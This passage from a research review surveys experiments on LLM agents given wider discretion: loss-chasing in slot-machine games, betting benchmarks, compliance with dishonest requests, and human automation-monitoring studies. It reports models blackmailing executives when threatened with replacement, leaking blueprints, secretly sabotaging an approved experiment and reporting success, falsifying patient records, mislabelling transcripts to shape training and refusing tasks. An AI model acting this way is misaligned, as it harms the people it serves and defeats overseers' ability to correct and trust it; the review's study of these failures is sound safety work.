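|---|---|---|---|---|---|
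| The experimenter, at $70 | 2% | 61% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 87% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

Letting the model choose its bet once or raising the limit made little difference to bankruptcy. Nearly all of the increase came when the model could choose again each round. Lee and colleagues describe the effect as "freedom-to-choose at root" and conclude that free betting raises bankruptcy because it lets the model choose a new stake after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens.

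### Freedom to choose, or playing for longer

The same table fits a simpler explanation, that the model went bankrupt because it kept playing. When it could choose a new bet each round, it bet less than half the experimenter's $70 but played about 16 times as many rounds. A player who bets a third of the starting money every round, without ever raising the bet, has a 69% chance of going bankrupt within 15 rounds. Continued play alone could therefore explain most of the 85% bankruptcy rate, and raising bets after losses could explain the rest.

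The bankruptcy rate with $70 bets was also low because the models stopped betting. If the balance fell below $70, the next bet was whatever was left, so a player who lost the first two bets had nothing. A player who keeps betting loses the first two bets 49% of the time. LLaMA went bankrupt in only 2% of these games because it usually either placed no bet or quit after its first loss. The two GPT models behaved similarly. When GPT-4o-mini had to bet $70, it bet in 36% of games and never bet again after a loss. When it could choose an amount up to $70, it bet in every game and always bet again after its first loss.

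Lee and colleagues answer this objection partly with Gemini. At the $70 maximum, Gemini placed a bet in every game under both rules, yet it went bankrupt in 62% of games with chosen bets and 20% with required ones. But it also played longer when it could choose, averaging 5.9 rounds against 2.9. The results look more favourable to their view at the $30 maximum, where Gemini bet again after a first loss almost every time under both rules, yet went bankrupt in 66% of games with chosen bets and only 12% with required ones. But required $30 bets use up $100 after four straight losses, which happens 24% of the time to a player who doesn't stop. The 12% rate suggests that Gemini often quit after its second or third loss, although 50 games leave a wide margin of error.

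They also compare games at the same total amount bet. By the time $200 had been bet, Gemini had gone bankrupt in 34% of games with chosen bets and 18% of games with required ones. This comparison is inconclusive because a game that ended after a single $70 bet still counts as not bankrupt by $200, so stopping early lowers the bankruptcy rate for the required-bet games.

The betting rule was what differed between the groups, so the freedom to choose bets still caused the extra bankruptcies, probably in large part by keeping the models in the game. The option of a small bet may make it easier to continue. After losing a first bet of $70, a model with fixed bets must either risk its last $30 or quit, while a model that chooses its bets can continue with $5.

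An experimenter could test this by recording the bets from one game and imposing them on a second copy of the model, which could only continue or stop. If the second copy quit sooner at the same stakes, that would show that choosing the bets makes the model keep playing. Lee and colleagues did not run this comparison. The answer would help the owner of a trading account decide how to limit an agent. If the agent's main fault is that it keeps trading, a limit on the number of trades or on the total loss would address it more directly than a cap on order size.

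### Profit targets

To study goals, Lee and colleagues used an investment game. In each round, the model either left with its money or put some of it into one of three gambles. In the version for the two open-weight models, LLaMA and Gemma, the mildest gamble had a 50% chance of returning 1.8 times the investment, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of returning 9 times. Both lose 10% on average, so a model that prefers the riskier one is more likely to lose all its money without getting a better average return.

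Of the four prompts, one was plain, one told the model to set its own target, one told it to maximise its reward, and one did both. Across the six models, the bankruptcy rate was about 19% without the target instruction and 36% with it. The models chose the riskiest gamble 26–32% of the time without that instruction and 38–42% with it. The instruction to maximise reward did not change the bankruptcy rate in this game, but in the slot machine game it was associated with more bankruptcies when the models could choose their bets.

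The effect varied widely across models. The bankruptcy rate rose from 16% to 50% for GPT-4o-mini and from 21% to 42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It rose by less than four percentage points for LLaMA and hardly at all for Gemma.

With the target instruction, the models also raised their targets during play in about half of the games, or in 25–37% counting only targets they stated outright. Without the instruction, the figures were 11–17% and about zero, but the comparison is weak because a model that hasn't set a target has nothing to raise. Still, the raised targets show that in many games the target did not work as a stopping rule.

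A target can cause ruin even if the model never raises it. Suppose a model starts with $100 and plays until it has either $200 or nothing. If the game loses money on average, the model must end with less than $100 on average, so it must lose everything more than half the time. With a $500 target, it must lose everything more than 80% of the time. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had already doubled its money to $200 when it named a target of at least $500. If it played until it reached that target or ran out of money, its chance of losing everything would be above 60%, whereas stopping would have kept the $200.

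This arithmetic applies to any target, whoever sets it. Lee and colleagues did not assign a target to any group, so they cannot show that self-set targets are worse than assigned ones. The models could already stop whenever they liked, so the target instruction added only a number to aim for and the freedom to revise it.

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) suggests that assigned goals can also keep a model playing. In the study, GPT-4.1 played a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person and chose its own bet sizes. The rich character had $10,000 and was told to preserve its wealth. It played 1.1 rounds on average. The poor character had $50 and was told to take calculated risks to improve its finances. It played an average of 37.4 rounds out of a possible 50, with an average bet of only $6.74. On the lowest-paying machine, which doubled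 the bet 35% of the time, bets of that size would lose about $2 per round, so $50 would last about 25 rounds. The characters differed in both wealth and goals, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. It also had no fixed-bet group. Still, the poor character made small bets over many rounds, which is another case in which much of the risk comes from continuing to play.

### How much depends on the prompt

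The wording of the prompt changed the results a great deal. When models could choose their bets on the slot machine, the bankruptcy rate across four of them averaged 11.5% with none of the extra prompt passages and 59% with all five. The experiment with equal limits used all five passages. With the plain prompt instead, two of its three models never went bankrupt at any limit, whether or not they could choose their bets.

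Stating both the payout and the chance of winning lowered bankruptcy rates by only about 5 to 8 points compared with other prompts that had the same number of extra passages. Advice worked better. In another run with a $70 limit, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. The gap in bankruptcy rates between free and fixed bets fell from 20 points to 2 for Gemini, from 14 to about zero for Gemma, and from 76 to 40 for LLaMA, which still went bankrupt in 47% of games with free bets. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this run, with or without the advice. These results suggest that some bankruptcies occurred because models had not worked out that the game was a bad one, or did not act on it.

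In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) raise the related concern that a language model has read many descriptions of gamblers and may simply continue the story that a casino prompt begins. They reviewed 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable states in them, including the slot-machine experiment, and none included a test that rules this out for a model trained on text. In the slot-machine experiment, half of the prompts also hinted at a hidden pattern, and the reasoning that Lee and colleagues class as an illusion of control was most prominent in those games.

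This objection is a strong reason not to call the models addicted. It does less to weaken the finding that letting models choose their own bets led to larger losses, since an agent loses the same money whether it is imitating a gambler or reasoning badly. But it does make it harder to predict what a model would do with a trading account, where the prompt doesn't mention a casino.

### Signals inside the models

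Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma just before each bet. After removing the effects of balance and round number, they could predict only about 17% of the variation in Gemma's betting aggression in the slot machine, and 11% of LLaMA's. Pushing the models' activity in the direction that predicted aggression did not change their bets. The researchers then built a different direction by comparing each model's own bold and cautious bets. Both models bet more when they added this second direction and less when they removed it. On Gemma, it carried over to other games in seven of ten combinations, one short of the passing threshold they had set in advance. Walsh and Barkett similarly found that they could tell from a newer Gemma model's activity whether a past result was settled, but could not reliably shift its bets by changing that signal. A monitor might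 therefore be able to detect risky betting from a signal even if changing that signal would not prevent it.

### Newer models and other tests of stake sizing

All six models that Lee and colleagues tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and no one seems to have published a direct repeat of the experiment on the leading 2026 models. There is reason to expect those models to behave differently, because *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering choose the option with the highest expected gain by default, which in the slot machine means not playing. But the trend across models isn't simple. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found large differences in how often four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, chose to gamble.

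The closest test of newer models is a season of football betting. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, gave five models a bankroll, historical data and real bookmakers' odds for the 2023–24 English Premier League, and told them to make the bankroll grow. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to bet:

f = [rp − (1 − p)] / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar on a winning bet. For the slot machine, p is 0.3 and r is 2, so f is −0.05. A negative value means the right bet is zero.

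Every model lost money on average over its five runs, and 6 of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy. The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, never went bankrupt and lost 8% and 11% on average. Some of their runs cut their bets instead of chasing losses. After a series of losses, one Claude run reduced its bets from 25% to 15% of the amount the formula gives. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that it could not beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

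The weaker models often described a sensible rule for sizing bets and then failed to apply it. In seven runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it when betting. One run of Kimi K2.5 ended when the model accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. This was a failure of execution, but it could do so much damage only because the model controlled the size of its bets.

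*KellyBench* doesn't show how much choosing their own stakes contributed to the models' losses, because it has no comparison group with fixed stakes. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts that were worse than the bookmakers'. The rules also required at least one bet on every match day, so a model could make its bets smaller but could not stop betting.

Language models also bet differently from one another on the 2026 World Cup. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) let Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok stake up to $100 of virtual money on each of the 104 matches. All four named the same most likely result in 92% of matches, but Gemini staked $8,660 in total and gained 4% on it, while Claude staked $1,519 and lost 18%. Grok bet more when it was more confident and gained 10%. Claude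 tended to bet more when it was less confident, often on outsiders whose chances it rated higher than the bookmakers did.

Betting a flat $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any of the four models made, at about the same rate of return as Grok's. This is only a rough benchmark for fixed stakes, because it changes the team backed as well as the amount bet, and favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Each match also had a new $100 limit, so a losing run could not bankrupt a model and gave it little reason to chase its losses.

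Other tests and deployments give models less control over how much they bet. *Prediction Arena* (2026), which has models trade on real prediction markets, limits each position to 15% of the account. In the live trading that *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes, a slider fixed how much the agents could borrow to trade. Taking the choice of stake away from the model does not guarantee safety. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) used the Kelly formula to set bets from models' forecasts, and many models' bankrolls fell to zero. The formula treats any disagreement between the forecast and the market as a real advantage, so an overconfident forecast leads to a large bet.

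## Experiments that leave goals vague or open

In the betting games, the experimenter could tell at once when a model had done badly because it lost money. Real instructions are often vaguer. An owner who tells a trading agent to "do whatever makes the most money" has not said whether it may break the exchange's rules. This vagueness can cause harm because the owner may be tacitly asking for something they would never request outright, or because the agent may do something the owner never wanted.

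### Cheating by turning a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how vagueness affects the person who delegates. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent per point reported, so a reported six earned 6 cents. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

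| Who reported the rolls | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A program that followed the participant's rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on one of three data sets (honest, partly dishonest or always six) | About 50% |
| A program controlled by a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, whichever kind it was, and they cheated about as often as the people who had no choice.

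Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat less when cheating makes it harder to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has plainly written a lie. Turning a dial towards profit lets people ask for cheating without saying so, because they express only a wish for money and the program works out which rolls to misreport.

This explanation fits the order of the results, but it doesn't explain why honesty fell by about 20 points even when people had to spell out the lie in rules, a drop the researchers had not expected. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and responsibility formed no clear pattern, so the evidence for moral discomfort comes only from what people chose.

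The dial result also depends on how the researchers defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the accuracy end counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Random choice can't fully explain the result, though. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls themselves. But some people who chose a middle setting may have meant it as a reasonable compromise, so fewer than 84–88% probably set out to cheat.

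The dial changed only how much dishonesty people were willing to ask for. They still set the goal and delegated only the execution. The program had no judgement to exercise and adjusted the reports until they added up to the total required by the dial setting.

### Agents that carry out dishonest requests

To study the agent's side, Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. People asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and did so no more often with the chatbot than with the human agent. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then carried out the instructions. The human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the writer intended.

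Both kinds of agent followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the writer wanted full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and the human agents 42%. The researchers repeated the test with a tax game, in which people could keep more of their earnings by under-reporting them, but this reduced a donation to the Red Cross. GPT-4 complied with 61% of requests for full cheating and people with 26%. In this game, writers did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare 83% of income, compared with 85% for human agents.

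The gap in compliance comes from the agents themselves, since it remained when each kind of agent received instructions written for the other. Wide discretion does not explain it. The human agents were more honest because they refused some instructions, even though refusing left them worse off. An agent that never refuses will be dishonest whenever its owner tells it to be.

The researchers tested three warnings meant to reduce compliance with requests to cheat: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting die rolls. They put each one in the system prompt, where a developer sets an agent's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating in the die game, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. Any of the warnings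 made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still mostly cheated unless the ban came at the end of the user's message. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, and a developer would have to write one for every task. All four models are old, and these rates may not hold for current ones.

### What would count as a different kind of failure

An honest owner has a different worry, which is that an agent with more say over its goals will fail in new ways. A new kind of failure should meet two conditions:

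- **It is absent under the narrower grant.** The same model, with the same task, tools and temptation but less discretion, should not fail this way at all.
- **The old safeguards miss it.** A check that catches the narrower agent's failures should let this one through.

Suppose an owner tells an agent to buy $500 of one company's stock, and the agent buys another company's stock instead. The owner can catch this mistake by comparing each order with the instruction. If an agent with discretion over its goals makes this mistake twice as often, the same check still works. But if it lowers its own profit target and then reports success, that would be a different kind of failure, and every order would still pass the check.

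It is hard to prove that an agent never fails, because an agent with no failures in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. Experimenters should decide on the categories of failure beforehand, because almost any two failures look different in kind if one describes them in enough detail.

### Targets that are ordered or merely rewarded

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; later updated with 2026 models) contains the largest comparison that keeps the task constant. In each of its 40 workplace tasks, a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial that needs 50 eligible people a day. The agent can edit the patient database, which holds 30 people who qualify and 25 whose test result is just above the cut-off. One model, MiniMax M2.7, wrote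 that the 25 results were probably data entry errors and replaced them with passing values.

Each task came in two versions with identical files, tools and rules. One version required the agent to ensure the outcome, while the other only described some benefit of reaching the target, which left the agent freer to accept missing it. A panel of language models then judged whether the agent had deliberately broken a rule.

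| Model | Violations when ordered | Violations when only rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |

Across the 473 pairs of runs, agents broke a rule in about 34% of runs when ordered to meet the target and 29% when only rewarded for meeting it, so wider discretion led to slightly fewer violations overall. Eight of the 12 models broke rules less often when the target was only rewarded, three broke them more often, and Claude Opus 4.7 never broke one in either version. Falsified records and similar violations occurred in both versions, so there is no sign that wider discretion produced a new kind of violation.

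Li and colleagues are more worried by the 30 pairs in which an agent broke a rule only when the target was rewarded rather than ordered, which they call "proactive deception". But each model ran each version only once, and small changes in wording can have a large effect. In two nearly identical tasks about checking statistics, models broke rules in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, a far larger gap than the one between ordered and rewarded targets. The ordered and rewarded versions both included a target, so the experiment can't show how agents would behave without one.

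When Li and colleagues later asked each model that had broken rules to judge its own violations, each identified between 61% and 96% of them as unethical, so ignorance of the rules does not fully explain their behaviour. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.5 broke rules in 21% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1.

### Prompts that invite initiative

A developer can also widen an agent's discretion by telling it to use its own judgement. In its May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said the model often took drastic steps when its system prompt included phrases such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it had access to a command line, and it found evidence of serious wrongdoing. These steps included locking users out of systems and emailing the press and the police. In one simulation, the model found evidence that a drug company was falsifying trial data and wrote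 to regulators and a news organisation before the user, who had asked only a loosely related question, could intervene.

The software developer Theo Browne turned this scenario into a test called SnitchBench, which gives a model incriminating company documents and an email tool. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) reproduced Browne's results for a prompt that told models to act boldly. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini contacted the government in every run, and o4-mini did so in just over a quarter. Claude Opus 4 also contacted the media in 80% of runs.

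Willison argues that the models were doing what they were told. The prompt instructed them to follow their conscience "even if it may conflict with routine procedures or expectations", and then gave them evidence of a crime. On this view, whoever wrote the prompt made the mistake. This seems mostly right for SnitchBench, but an owner who writes "be bold" in a trading agent's instructions probably isn't thinking of letters to the regulator. The agent has to guess how far the permission goes.

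These emails come close to meeting the second condition for a new kind of failure. A reviewer checking the agent's work for mistakes might find none, because the accusations could be accurate, although blocking outside email would stop the agent from sending them. The first condition is more doubtful, because prompts that invite initiative may strengthen a tendency that was already there. Anthropic searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted, and found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4 and 36 to 45 for each of three other Claude models. Claude Opus 4 also tended to tidy up large parts of a program when asked to make one change.

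### Goals that conflict with the company's

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers as an email agent at a fictional company. The agent could read all company email and send messages without approval. In one scenario, it learned that an executive was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. In another, a rival company asked it for confidential military blueprints.

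Anthropic varied whether the system prompt gave the agent a goal that the company was now abandoning, such as serving American interests, and whether emails revealed that the company would replace the agent that day. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: threat of replacement only | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Leaked blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
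| Claude Opus 4 | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 80% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 65% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 15% | 6% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing a difference in kind, because behaviour that was almost absent in one condition became common in another. A check on how well the agent handled routine email would have missed this behaviour.

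However, the change came from the agent's situation, not from wider discretion. The agent had the same access and the same freedom to send email in every version. Either a threat of replacement or a goal conflict was enough by itself. Many models blackmailed under a threat of replacement even when they had no assigned goal, and all the models leaked blueprints at least sometimes under a goal conflict without a threat. In the versions with a conflict, the agent defended an assigned goal against the people entitled to change it, unlike the betting models, which set their own profit targets. In effect, the agent decided without authorization whether its old goal still applied.

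The content of the goal mattered too. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, each in conflict with the company's. The share of runs in which it leaked the blueprints ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to promote individual autonomy. Telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaks from 96% to 75%. Anthropic advises developers to be careful about strongly instructing a model to pursue a goal.

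Later training changed the results without reducing what the agent was allowed to do, so how an agent handles a goal conflict depends heavily on its training as well as its instructions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later Claude models. In experiments on an older model, training on conversations in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma produced about the same improvement with a 28th as much data. It also improved behaviour more broadly.

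### Two opposite failures in newer models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had to help run an experiment that its project leader had approved but the agent had objected to. In another, a company founder asked the agent to help hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. Each model ran each simulation 20 times.

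| Model | Interfered with the experiment without permission | Altered records to hide the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In most cases of interference, the agent told the team what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 runs. In one of them, it replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment had no effect, and reported that everything had gone well.

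Grok 4.3 rarely interfered but nearly always helped with the fraud, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. This suggests that obeying too readily and acting too independently are different kinds of failure, and that a developer could reduce one without reducing the other. GPT-5.5 showed both failures in one run of the fraud simulation. It sent investors the misleading figure, then warned them not to rely on it after the founder had told it to stop. Neither simulation included a version that gave the agent less discretion, so they don't show which of these failures less discretion would prevent. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models, which makes the failure rates a poor basis for ranking the models.

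They did vary how much the instructions left open in a simpler experiment. Models had to label transcripts in which another AI refused its operator's instructions for ethical reasons. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt warned that this label would help train future models not to refuse. When the instructions asked only whether the AI had followed its operator's instructions, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of cases. When the instructions stated that an ethical refusal still counts as non-compliance, it gave the wrong label in only 7% of cases. However, it returned no valid label in 76%, mostly because it refused the task.

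The expected use of the label influenced the answers. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that the "compliant" label would discourage refusals in future models, the error rate under the loose instructions fell from 86% to 17%. The rate was 28% with no warning, so the model also gave wrong labels when it had not been given a reason to falsify them.

Giving the models one more choice helped. With the loose instructions and the original warning, the researchers added a third label that let the model decline to answer:

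| Model | Wrong labels without the option to decline | Wrong labels with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 17% |

None of the Claude models gave the correct label when they had the option to decline, so the option would reduce the false answers an owner gets without adding true ones. But an owner who knows that an agent has declined can ask someone else. Letting an agent decline widens its discretion differently from letting it choose its own goal, because it gives an agent that objects to a task an alternative to sabotage.

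### Whether the scenarios invite the behaviour

Many of these scenarios strongly suggest the harmful act to the agent. An email about an affair next to one about a shutdown at 5 p.m. reads like the set-up for a blackmail story. Anthropic acknowledges that its prompts may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses a detail because it is there. Anthropic also deliberately blocked the harmless ways for the agent to reach its goal.

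Kutasov and colleagues think this is a large part of the explanation. They think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about how AIs behave in fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, also recounts a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation in Anthropic's experiment depended on one line of the system prompt about the agent's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Walls draws a less reassuring conclusion from this, because real prompts will contain careless lines too.

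Suspecting a test was associated with less misbehavior in one experiment but not in another. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If the model believed these stated conclusions, artificial tests could understate the problem. In the research simulation, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model, and it also hid its interference most often.

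The objection applies most strongly to the absolute rates. Comparisons are safer when both versions share the same artificial setting and differ by only a sentence or two, as in the tests of ordered and rewarded targets. Comparisons in the goal-conflict experiments are less safe, because adding a conflict also makes the scenario a better story. The die-roll experiments on people avoid the problem of models imitating fiction, although participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. Measuring how often agents overreach when nobody has planted a temptation requires records of real use.

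## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation

In the experiments on bets and goals, no one monitored the language models as they acted. Since the Second World War, psychologists have used radar screens and simulated cockpits to study how well people do this kind of monitoring. Their experiments can separate causes of poor monitoring that look the same to an observer, such as fading alertness and having too many other tasks.

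### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched for submarines by radar over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. About 12 times in each half-hour, or roughly once in 150 movements, the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to report it.

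*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Later researchers found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks, with at least half of the loss occurring in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

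Researchers still disagree about what declines. People might get worse at telling signals from other events, which would lower their sensitivity (d'), or they might only require stronger evidence before reporting a signal. In the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d' fell. Lapses of attention make the two explanations hard to separate. A person who looks away for a minute reports no signals and raises no false alarms, so they appear both less sensitive and more cautious. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 2022 reanalysis of a large experiment, which found that lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

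Part of the decline may be a reasonable adjustment. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies suggested that people begin by overestimating how often signals occur and report fewer as they learn the true rate. An owner who is suspicious of a trading agent at first and relaxes after an hour of good trades might show the same pattern.

People also detect fewer signals when the harmless events between them come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. An agent that shows its overseer every small step may therefore be harder to watch than one that shows fewer steps. The effect of more complicated displays is less clear. Jerison found that people watching three displays got worse from the first signal. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline over several hours with up to 36 sources, but their participants missed many signals throughout.

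### Doing other work while the machine runs

Most overseers have other tasks to do. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 people three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in two tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges for them.

Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a gauge drifted away from its normal position. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. If not, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also told them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

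For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9 depending on the participant. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. In both halves, the computer missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, which participants had to catch themselves. Participants whose computer varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of these faults, while those whose computer was constant continued to catch far fewer.

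*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people across two experiments. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. The researchers think people form a fixed view of a machine that behaves consistently and stop questioning it, but can't settle on a view when its behavior varies.

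The level of constant reliability made no significant difference in the 1992 experiment. People whose computer missed seven faults per block caught about the same share of them as people whose computer missed two. This fits poorly with the idea that people check a machine more when it misses more faults, although with so few participants the researchers could have overlooked a moderate difference. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the people used to constant reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the others.

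In the second experiment of 1993, people had only to monitor the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the computer's reliability was constant.

People saw the faults when they had nothing else to do, so the faults were not too hard to see. The result also shows that people who are used to a consistent machine miss its failures only when something else competes for their attention. In the simulation, the target drifted whenever someone neglected the joystick, but a neglected gauge usually caused no trouble because the computer was handling it. The need for a competing task distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in people who had only one task.

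The same person could therefore oversee an agent well in one job and poorly in another, depending on what else the job involves. The researchers' instructions may have contributed to the poor monitoring, since participants who neglected the gauges were partly doing as told. But both groups received the same instructions, so this cannot explain the gap between them.

### Failures that almost never come

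Even the better computer in these experiments missed one fault in eight, far too many for a real cockpit. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Only about half of the people who also had manual tasks noticed the failure. Fewer noticed when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

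In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and watched several displays for failures. They also tested whether people would catch a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. People did worse as they gained experience with the system and when displays took more thought to read.

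Reliability mattered here, although it had made no significant difference in 1992. The likely reason is the range of reliability tested. A computer that misses two faults every ten minutes is plainly unreliable, as is one that misses seven. The computer has to be much better than that before people go for long stretches in which checking turns up nothing.

In both of Bailey and Scerbo's studies, people trusted the automation more and monitored it less well when it was more reliable. In Bailey's 2004 dissertation on two very similar studies, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, people who reported more trust and confidence in automation also monitored less well overall. This does not show that trust caused the misses, because more reliable automation also gives people fewer failures to practise on, and either greater trust or less practice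 could make them worse at spotting the next failure.

How well people monitor very reliable machines is also hard to measure. If each participant sees one failure, the experiment records only whether that person caught it. An experimenter would then need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups that catch 50% and 70% of failures.

### Taking over from the machine

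An overseer who notices a failure may still have to finish the work. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. They compared five levels of control, similar to those on Sheridan and Verplank's scale: the person decided alone, or the system recommended an option, acted with the person's approval, acted unless the person vetoed it, or decided alone.

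In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions after the system failed than people who had been deciding for themselves. The slower group also had poorer situation awareness, in that they still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working things out to passively receiving the results. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, which suggests that keeping people involved in the decision helps.

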